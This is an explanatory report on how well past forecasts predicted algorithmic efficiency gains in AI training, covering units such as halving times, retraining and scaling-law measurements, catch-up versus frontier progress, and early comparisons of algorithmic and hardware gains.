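# How Well Past Forecasts Predicted Algorithmic Efficiency Gains in AI

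## What was forecast, and how such a forecast can be scored

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) system means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until the network does a task well. This takes a great deal of arithmetic, which researchers call training compute and count in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, with the hardware held constant. It rises when researchers find better network designs or training procedures, and its growth over time is called algorithmic progress.

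Since about 2013, report writers, survey respondents, tournament forecasters and company leaders have given numerical estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency. These estimates matter because if efficiency doubles, a laboratory can train last year's system with half the compute, or train a stronger one with the same compute. Forecasts of when AI will reach some capability therefore usually include a guess about efficiency, whether stated or implied.

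### Efficiency, chips, budgets and data

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured efficiency gains by counting the operations needed to train different networks to the same accuracy. The target was set by AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, and required the right label to be among the top five guesses for 79.1% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet to reach it, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations in each pass. OpenAI, where both authors worked, likened the effect to inflation, since a unit of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012, just as a dollar's value changes from year to year.

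Cheaper chips reduce the dollar cost of training but not this count of operations. Hernandez and Brown cite a public contest, DAWNBench, whose entrants cut the cost of training to a higher ImageNet accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. At that accuracy, Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold saving in operations over four years. Faster chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of each chip's capacity also lower the dollar cost. The price of using a finished model is an even less direct measure of algorithmic efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of a fixed capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, partly because of hardware and pricing.

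Larger budgets are easier to distinguish from algorithmic efficiency gains. A laboratory that triples its spending at constant chip prices triples its physical compute without changing its algorithmic efficiency.

Data complicates the split between compute and algorithms. A larger dataset counts as more compute, because training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) multiplied by the amount of training data. But cleaner or better-chosen text lets a model reach the same performance with fewer operations, and the usual methods credit that saving to algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, state that their statistical model cannot distinguish better data from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that "algorithmic progress" is something of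 a misnomer for this reason. A small-scale experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, attributed a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025 to data and a 3.7-fold gain to changes in the models.

The confusion comes from how most researchers estimate efficiency: they work out how much improvement the growth of compute explains and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the Solow residual in economics, the part of growth that capital and labour don't explain. A residual also includes the effects of any other factors the analyst left out.

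### Units, effective compute and compounding

Forecasters have expressed the rate of efficiency gains in several units. The halving time is the time in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half. The yearly factor is the multiple by which efficiency grows in a year. With a halving time of *h* months, the yearly factor is 2 to the power 12/*h*. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so the rate in OOM a year is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor.

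| Halving time | Yearly factor | OOM a year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1.26x | 0.10 | 3.2x |
| 24 months | 1.41x | 0.15 | 5.7x |
| 16 months | 1.68x | 0.23 | 13x |
| 9 months | 2.5x | 0.40 | 102x |
| 8 months | 2.8x | 0.45 | 181x |
| 2 months | 64x | 1.8 | about 1 billion x |

Percentages and continuous growth rates are easy to misread. A factor of 1.68x a year is growth of 68%, not 168%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a halving time of 8.4 months as a rate of "0.99 per year". That rate is a natural logarithm, so it means a factor of 2.7 a year, not a near-doubling. Rounding causes smaller discrepancies. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives one estimate as 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, about 60x, and also as a two-month halving time,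 although exactly two months would be 64x.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the largest training runs used 300,000 times more physical compute in 2018 than in 2012. They multiplied this by a 25-fold efficiency gain to get 7.5 million times more effective compute. By this estimate, someone with only 2012 methods would have needed 7.5 million times the 2012 compute to match the systems of 2018.

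Ho and colleagues define the quantity through its parts. In their model better algorithms make a network act as if it had more parameters and more data than it has. If effective parameters double every *T*<sub>N</sub> months and effective data every *T*<sub>D</sub> months, with the physical amounts unchanged, the doubling time of effective compute is

*T*<sub>C</sub> = 1 / (1/*T*<sub>N</sub> + 1/*T*<sub>D</sub>).

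Two gains that each double efficiency every 16 months together double it every 8 months. Even an exactly correct forecast of data efficiency alone would therefore look far too slow when compared with a measurement of the combined gain.

Small errors in a forecast's growth rate compound into large errors in the predicted level of efficiency. Suppose a forecaster expects efficiency to double every two years, but it triples every year. After one year the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.1, which few people would notice among noisy measurements. After five years the forecaster expects a 5.7-fold gain, but the true gain is 243-fold, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 43. After ten years that factor exceeds 1,800. At the forecast rate, the gain that took five years would have taken almost sixteen.

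A scorer could describe this mistake as a factor of 43, a factor of 2.1 per year, or a forecast halving time of 24 months against an actual 7.6 months. All three are correct but leave very different impressions. Comparing yearly rates in orders of magnitude (here, 0.15 forecast against 0.48 actual) avoids the worst of this problem because the result does not grow with the length of the forecast.

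### Kinds of claim

The simplest forecast is a rate, for instance that compute requirements will halve every two years. A scorer can compare it with the measured trend for the same period. Forecasters often give no end date, so the scorer has to decide how many years the rate was supposed to hold.

Other forecasts name a level and a date. For example, a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese language model that scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, in September 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated the model's training compute at 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The commenter predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least training compute needed to reach a score of 65 would be about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, with an 80% chance that the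 figure would lie between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The central value implies a 12.7-fold fall in a year. The forecast includes almost everything needed to score it, although the commenter had to assume that the index would behave predictably for twelve months.

A claim about the share of progress due to algorithms is harder to score, because a share depends on what else grew. If physical compute grows 4x a year and efficiency 3x, algorithms account for 44% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth slows to 2x, the share rises to 61%, even if efficiency still grows 3x. Shares of performance gains are also hard to score because, when several inputs improve together, the credit each receives depends on the order in which the analyst adds them. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) averages over every possible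 order, a method from game theory known as Shapley values. Even with this method, algorithms accounted for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to one later image classifier (ResNet50) and 41% of the improvement to another (BiT-L), so a forecast of "about half" could pass or fail depending on which models are compared.

Many forecasts of efficiency are assumptions inside larger models built mainly to predict something else. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies yearly growth of 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms to get 11.25x, which it rounds down to 10x. With the same hardware growth, 3.75x from investment and 2x from algorithms would give the same total. The overall forecast would then look accurate even though the efficiency assumption was wrong, so that assumption needs to be scored separately.

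### What a fair score needs

The forecast and the measurement have to cover the same task and the same level of performance on it. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the rate Hernandez and Brown reported could vary about tenfold with the choice of an easy or difficult accuracy threshold. Old methods can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so algorithms seem to have contributed little. Those methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a difficult threshold, which makes nearly all the gain look algorithmic. If a forecast names no threshold, its score can therefore depend heavily on which one the scorer picks.

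The forecast and the measured gains should also cover the same years. Hernandez and Brown list a fivefold saving in the compute needed to train a system to play the video game Dota 2, achieved over two months, which is equivalent to efficiency doubling every 25 days. They warn that this result should not be grouped with seven-year trends from a whole field, because it came mostly from one research group over a short period. Projecting that rate forward for five years would give an absurdly large gain.

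Checking that two figures describe the same quantity takes more work, since they can agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months from separate sources. Although these are similar, they don't all measure the same quantity, because two are for the compute used to train a model and the third is for the compute used to run it (inference). Definitions don't always separate the two. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model more efficient if it saves either kind of compute.

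A forecast's score also depends on the choice of baseline. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes that progress can be measured by how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance, or by how much less 2024 methods need to match 2020 performance. The two answers coincide only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where it does not, using a series of ever larger transformers (the network design behind current language models) that activate only part of the network for each input. The series' efficiency grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, an older design that gains less from extra compute, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of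 Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a doubling time holds only for a stated amount of compute. Most of the older forecasts don't state an amount, which makes their scores less certain.

Finally, a forecast should come with a range. Without one, a scorer can say how far off the central number was but not whether the result should have surprised the forecaster. A range can also be too wide to test the forecast. MIRI's post forecast a 20-fold gain over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, which very few outcomes would contradict. Measurements have ranges too. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A forecast of 12 months falls inside that interval, so it is not a clear miss.

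### Catch-up and frontier progress

Many forecasts are affected by the difference between catch-up and frontier progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* defines catch-up progress as the rate at which the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Researchers can measure this from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain at the scale of the largest current training runs, so it measures how much further the same compute will take a leading laboratory. Observing it directly would require training a model with old methods at today's scale, which laboratories have little reason to do. Researchers instead train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

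*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes a related distinction between an "access effect", where more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", where each developer can reach a higher level.

Catch-up can be much faster because followers learn from leaders. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of the original's capabilities at 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, and distillation would not have helped anyone build BERT because no such model existed yet to learn from.

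A forecast of tenfold efficiency growth in a year could therefore be right by one measure and wrong by another. If a small company used a leading model's outputs to match it with a tenth of the compute, while the leading laboratory's new methods were worth only a doubling of its own compute budget, the forecast would be exact for catch-up but five times too high for the frontier. It would have helped policymakers worried about how soon many groups could train a dangerous model, but not anyone trying to predict the following year's strongest model.

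Catch-up measurements can also understate efficiency gains. Hernandez and Brown argue that the largest gains often come before a capability first appears, when a new method reduces the compute needed for a training run from an impossible amount to a large but feasible one. They guess that scaling up DQN, a 2013 game-playing method, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used. Catch-up measurements miss that gain because they start only once AlphaGo exists.

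## What later measurements found

Researchers have measured algorithmic efficiency by retraining old networks, by fitting equations to hundreds of published results, and by tracking which model reached each level of capability with the least compute. Their estimates for AI training, including error bars, range from about 1.1x to 300x a year, according to Epoch AI. The estimates vary this much mainly because data are scarce. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks (standard tests) usually soon stop being useful because new models score close to full marks.

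### Retraining old image classifiers

The most direct method is retraining, which Hernandez and Brown applied to image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They mostly used existing open-source versions of popular networks and changed few of the suggested settings. For each network, they multiplied the operations per training image by the number of images per pass through the dataset and by the number of passes needed to match AlexNet.

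The 44-fold saving means that the number of operations needed halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.68x a year. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip performance every two years, would have given an 11x gain. The saving came in steps, with GoogLeNet needing 4.3 times fewer operations than AlexNet in 2014 and ShuffleNet needing 25 times fewer by 2018, a year before EfficientNet.

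Hernandez and Brown give no confidence interval, and small choices change their result. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy, almost its final 79.1%, after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the measured efficiency gain would have been 30x if training had stopped there. They also smoothed the schedule that sets how large an adjustment the network makes at each stage of training. This hardly affected final accuracy but often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four. Other choices lower the estimate. Only AlexNet's designers had tuned their network for AlexNet's level of accuracy, so more tuning could only have made the newer networks look more efficient.

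Efficiency improved at a similar rate for a harder target, ResNet-50, a later and more accurate classifier. The compute needed to match it fell tenfold in four years, which Hernandez and Brown report as a halving time of 17 months. Efficiency improved faster in machine translation, where a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a gain of about 3.9x a year. That figure compares just two systems, and comparing a different pair gave a 9x gain in one year.

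Most researchers who discussed the 44x figure with Hernandez and Brown found it surprisingly high. This is only informal evidence that people in the field had expected slower progress. Ajeya Cotra drew on the 16-month figure in her 2020 report on AI timelines.

### Separating algorithms from compute with a scaling law

Retraining is practical only for tasks that old networks could already do at a size that is affordable to train. To cover more models, researchers fit an equation to published results. The equation is based on a scaling law, a regular relationship between a network's size, its amount of training data and its performance.

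For their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models that researchers had tested on three standard bodies of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They had all the figures they needed for 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better.

Their starting point was a 2022 scaling law known as Chinchilla, after the language model that its discoverers trained:

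*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate. Adding parameters shrinks the second term, and adding data shrinks the third.

Ho and colleagues then added time by letting the effective parameters and data grow every year:

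*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* × e<sup>*g*<sub>N</sub>(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup> and *D*<sub>eff</sub> = *D* × e<sup>*g*<sub>D</sub>(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>

*Y* is the year of publication, *Y*<sub>0</sub> a reference year, and the two growth rates *g*<sub>N</sub> and *g*<sub>D</sub> stand for algorithmic progress.

Fitting this equation separates the effect of algorithms from that of compute by comparing models. If two models from the same year differ only in size, the gap between their losses shows the effect of size. If two models have the same size and amount of training data, but one dates from 2016 and the other from 2021, the fit attributes the newer model's lower loss to the year. Real models seldom form such pairs, so the researchers chose the constants that best predicted all the losses together.

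Together, the two rates gave the 8.4-month halving time, or a gain of 2.7x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a rate of roughly 2x to 6x a year from a 2024 study, which matches the narrower interval after rounding.

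The main weakness of this method is that later models are usually both larger and better designed, so the data contain few clean comparisons. When Ho and colleagues excluded transformers and fitted the equation to the remaining models, the central estimate of the halving time barely changed, at 8.8 months, but it was no longer statistically significant. They extrapolated their best-known figure, a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, from the yearly rate, and observed no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. The study also covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

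Erdil and Besiroglu had used the same idea in 2022 on more than 100 image classifiers, taking accuracies from the original papers instead of retraining the networks. They modelled accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising with effective compute and the other with effective data, so a shortage of either keeps accuracy low. In logarithms, their fitted equation for effective compute is

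*C* = 0.889 + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute).

One year of progress therefore had about the same effect as multiplying compute by e<sup>0.159/0.154</sup>, or 2.8. After refitting the equation to many random resamples of the data, Erdil and Besiroglu reported a mean halving time of 8.95 months, or 2.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months (10x to 1.4x a year). Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, a later forecasting tool, gives the same central rate, expressed as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775.

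In logarithmic terms, this is nearly twice the rate that Hernandez and Brown found. Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations, but neither fully accounts for the gap. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, but their own estimate for a slightly lower target, 60% accuracy on the first guess, is a halving time of 7.7 months, far from Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. The second is that retrained networks benefit from modern software libraries, but both studies count operations mainly from a network's design and length of training, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that the retrained AlexNet had better starting values, which could have slightly reduced the measured gain.

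Chance alone may explain the difference between the two results. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), a summary of their work, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that 16 months lies inside their interval, so the results don't contradict each other.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Predicting Wikipedia text is a narrow test of a language model, and few people now choose a model by its loss. Benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge measure something closer to what users want, but most cover too small a range of difficulty to compare models from different years. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

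Each model first received a single number for capability, and each benchmark received one for difficulty. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be placed on the same scale, because other models' results link their benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 2.65.

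The efficiency estimate then rests on a simple equation:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

In the equation *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, *C* is a model's capability, *F* its training compute, *k* the value of additional compute, and *b* the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, the researchers needed models trained with different amounts of compute but the same methods and data. They found three suitable families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. Any other model's *b* can then be calculated by subtracting *k* ln *F* from its capability.

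Among the most capable models of their day, excluding distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same improvement through compute alone would take e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> times as much compute, so the compute required for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year.

The range around this figure is 1x to 50x, mostly because three families are too few to estimate *k* precisely. The LLaMA family implies 5x a year, LLaMA 2 implies 4x, and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20x. The choice of family matters because *k* enters the calculation twice. If compute contributes less, more of the observed progress must have come from algorithms, and each unit of that progress would have taken more compute to match. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

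Another estimate uses the models with the highest *b* at each date instead of the most capable ones. A model has to use compute well to have the highest *b*, whereas it can be the most capable because its developer spent heavily. By this measure, efficiency rose 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that progress sped up from 2.7x a year before 2023 to 6x afterwards. The ranges overlap almost completely, and the two studies measured different things, since benchmark scores also reflect some of the gains from post-training. The 2025 equation also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, and the data were insufficient to test this.

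### A line through the cheapest models

An analyst can measure algorithmic progress without equations for loss or capability by finding the least compute anyone has used to reach a given score. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025, applies this method to language models released between 2023 and 2025. It measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

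For a score of 30, for example, the method takes the models that scored at least 30 and keeps each one that used less compute than all the earlier ones. Five models qualified between December 2024 and September 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of their compute against release date falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, so the least compute needed for a score of 30 fell about 17-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* repeats this for scores from 5 to 65 in steps of five.

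The yearly factor varied widely by score. It was 2.1x at a score of 50, based on two models released about a month apart, and almost 30,000x at 45. The median across all levels was 16x. The 60x in the title is a weighted average. The author chose the weights by judgement and gave none to scores of 50 and above because so few models had reached them. Leaving out the score of 45 and keeping the other weights would lower the average from 57x to about 25x. The median is the better summary because one extreme level can't move it far.

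Even 16x is far above what the scaling-law studies found. Part of the difference is real, because followers learn from leaders and the scores also reflect post-training, which a fit to pre-training loss leaves out.

The method also tends to produce rates that are too high. Estimates of training compute contain errors, and the method keeps only the lowest estimates, so it selects models whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated and discards most of those whose compute it has overestimated. In an early version of the analysis, mistaken estimates for a couple of models produced rates as high as 200x a year.

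Inefficient models at the start of a line cause a similar problem. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the dataset to score 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also scored 45 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used far less compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 used compute inefficiently, not because algorithms improved tenfold in a week.

Recent reasoning models make training efficiency harder to interpret because they write out long chains of working before they answer. This raises their scores but uses more compute per answer, which the method doesn't count. One comparison in the post suggests that longer answers don't explain all of the gain. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reasoned at length and beat the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the base versions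 of the two models, before any training in reasoning, scored about the same, so a large saving in training compute remains without the longer answers.

A commenter on the post argued that Grok 3 and another costly model, Llama 3.1-405B, had driven the results. The author removed both models and got a weighted average of 44x, with the median unchanged at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data. The author and the commenter agreed, however, that 3x a year was too low for catch-up progress. *Rosetta Stone* had tried much the same method in an appendix, found a median of about 10x and a range from 2x to 400x, and judged the method quite unreliable.

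### Gains that grow with scale

The scaling-law studies assume that progress is a steady stream of improvements, each saving the same proportion of compute for small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. At around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, a tiny training run by current standards, all the innovations they tested together gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated.

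Measuring how the advantage changed with scale revealed most of the missing gain. At 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, taken as a typical budget for 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers alone gave an extrapolated efficiency gain of 352x. In logarithmic terms, this was 72% of all the gains measured. Most of the rest came from the Chinchilla result, which corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more data.

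Epoch AI reports that in these experiments a modern transformer was 6.3 times more efficient than an LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Between those points, the advantage grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute in the largest training runs grows about 5x a year. If the same pattern held at that scale, efficiency relative to LSTMs would roughly double every year even without new inventions. Epoch AI's own conversion of the results gives 2.23x a year at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

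Ho and colleagues had reached a very different estimate for the transformer of 7.2x, with an interval from 3.3x to 45.7x, or about a fifth of all algorithmic progress in logarithmic terms. In their equation, the transformer lowered the loss by a fixed proportion, and its advantage could not grow with scale. Other versions, in which the benefit of extra parameters and data could change over time, predicted the data almost as well, and they could not tell from their dataset which version was right. They also warned that extrapolating over many years ignored the dependence on scale.

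Gundlach and colleagues trained models with between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and their LSTMs with less than 10<sup>17</sup>. Conclusions about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP therefore require extending the trend by at least five orders of magnitude, over which the pattern might change. The experiments also leave out better data and post-training. Epoch AI adds that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute. Gains that come from making training runs larger can't easily explain that.

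Dependence on scale is only a limited problem for judging past forecasts. Most forecasters correctly expected training runs to keep growing, so developers obtained the larger savings. A forecaster who predicted 2.7x a year for the largest models would have been right even if most of the gain came from one invention in 2017. But the measured rate doesn't show what would have happened if compute had stopped growing, so a forecast for that situation would need a different test.

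### One-off gains, better data and distillation

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that the transformer and the Chinchilla correction were important, but estimates that all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have together raised efficiency by less than 10x, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3x for models that activate only part of the network for each input, less than 1.5x for five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2x for innovations they didn't cover. These numbers are informed guesses, since Byrnes has no experience training language models and says he wrote the piece quickly.

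He attributes much of the remaining progress to work that can't keep compounding. Engineers can make a training run faster by using each chip more fully or storing numbers with fewer digits. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main steps, sped up some training runs threefold. But no one can use more than 100% of a chip or store a number in less than one bit. A company that expands its computing cluster may also need a lot of this work just to keep its chips as busy as before. If it counts this work as algorithmic progress and also counts the new chips, it counts the same gain twice.

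This objection applies less to the studies above, which count operations, than to dollar costs and to estimates by company leaders, such as the 4x a year that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that cost about $43,000. Costs therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months, which is close to the result of Ho and colleagues. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6x of the saving, better learning methods for 5x, faster code for 2.5x and better data for 8x. Only learning methods and data reduce the number of operations. Together they would give 40x, or 1.7x a year, slightly below the bottom of Ho and colleagues' interval. The comparison shows that a similar halving time can come from a different mix of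 causes, but it can't overturn their estimate, because the split is a rough guess and GPT-2 is a modest target.

Epoch AI gives data an even larger role and thinks it accounts for most of the recent gains. Its overview compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, and the differences between the two designs seem far too small to explain that. The measured rates include gains from data, so data's share matters only for a forecast that explicitly excluded data.

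Distillation is harder to account for because the smaller model's compute total leaves out the compute used for the original model. Byrnes considers distillation the main reason that models have become cheaper to run at a fixed quality. *Rosetta Stone* excluded distilled models from its main estimate and still found gains of 6x a year, which suggests that distillation doesn't fully explain the rapid gains in training efficiency. But developers don't always disclose whether they used distillation, so some distilled models may have remained in the data.

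Epoch AI offers a simpler comparison in support of fast progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scored much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Comparing this gap with the effect of compute on other GPT models gives an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year. Because the two models used similar compute, the comparison doesn't depend on guessing how an old design would perform at a much larger scale, but it can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

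A further criticism could lower the measured rates much more. Parker Whitfill points out that statistical models of this kind treat all laboratories as equally advanced at any given date, although some have better methods and data than others. If those laboratories also train larger models, the fit may attribute the effect of their better methods to compute, though other patterns could bias the result in the opposite direction. Whitfill argues that growth could be as much as nine times slower than one such paper estimated. Applied to Ho and colleagues' central rate of 2.7x, that would mean only about 1.1x a year. Epoch AI's overview, whose author also worked on the criticised paper, calls the objection potentially devastating. The overview still considers growth of several times a year likely, because different methods and individual comparisons all support this. Its best guess, including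 post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

### Measured rates for scoring forecasts

The table below gives yearly factors. The 2.7x rate from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study is the closest match for forecasts about training language models up to 2023. The 6x rate for the most capable models is the closest match for the years since, although its range is very wide. The 16x rate suits only forecasts of catch-up progress.

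The meaning of the low and high values varies by row. They are 95% confidence intervals for the fitted image-classification rate and for next-word prediction. For the two rows on benchmark capability, they cover the results from the three LLaMA families. For catch-up, they are the author's own 80% interval, which also covers the following year. The low value for AlexNet-level accuracy comes from the 30-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown would have found with a shorter AlexNet training run. A dash means the researchers gave no suitable value.

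| Measure | Period | Source | Low | Central | High | Central rate in OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, AlexNet-level accuracy | 2012–2019 | Hernandez and Brown | 1.6x | 1.7x | – | 0.23 |
| Image classification, fitted scaling law | 2012–2022 | Erdil and Besiroglu | 1.4x | 2.5x | 10x | 0.40 |
| Machine translation, pairs of systems | 2014–2017 | Hernandez and Brown | – | 3.9x | 9x | 0.60 |
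| Language models, next-word prediction | 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.8x | 2.7x | 6.3x | 0.43 |
| Language models, changes in design and training at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | LSTMs to modern transformers | Gundlach and colleagues, yearly rate from Epoch AI | – | 2.2x | – | 0.35 |
| Language models, benchmark capability, most capable models | about 2023–2025 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1x | 6x | 50x | 0.78 |
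| Language models, benchmark capability, most efficient models | about 2023–2025 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3x | 9x | 40x | 0.95 |
| Language models, catch-up | 2023–2025 | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 2x | 16x | 200x | 1.21 |

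## Early estimates and expert surveys on algorithms versus hardware

All the measurements in the previous section date from 2020 or later. Before then, people often judged how fast algorithms were improving by comparing them with computer hardware, for which they had better records. Some of these comparisons strongly favoured algorithms. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a study of progress in algorithms, cites a 2010 statement by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology that performance gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors.

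### Six domains in 2013

Katja Grace, then a visiting fellow at MIRI, reached a more modest conclusion in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She found that gains from algorithms in several areas of computing had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

| Domain | Evidence | Rate of improvement | Algorithms compared with hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula) | Competitions from 2007 to 2011, on fixed hardware | About 10% less time a year | – |
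| Chess and Go | Ratings of the best programs | About 50 rating points a year in chess, one handicap stone a year in Go | Roughly equal |
| Factoring large numbers | Record factorisations | 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | A 2004 report promoting large-scale simulation | – | Roughly equal |
| Operations research (such as finding the cheapest production plan) | Successive versions of commercial software, on fixed hardware | Speed doubled every year | – |
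| Machine learning | Accuracy in speech, translation and vision | Steeply diminishing gains, with some recent exceptions in vision | – |

Where hardware had changed along with the programs, Grace estimated the total improvement, subtracted hardware's probable contribution and attributed the rest to software. This split can be uncertain, as chess shows. In chess's Elo rating system, the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that the stronger one wins. Chess programs gained 50 points a year, and users of chess forums credited a doubling of processor speed with about 60. If speed doubled every two years, hardware would account for 30 of each year's 50 points and software for the other 20, or two-thirds as much.

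Other estimates of hardware's effect lead to very different results. Experiments in the 1970s suggested that a sixfold increase in speed added about 200 points, or 77 per doubling, although stronger programs gained less. When a Swedish rating group moved to faster computers in 2008, Grace could attribute only 0 to 30 points to the doubled processor speed. On these estimates, software could have contributed anywhere from about 11 points a year to all 50. Grace thought hardware accounted for about half of the gain.

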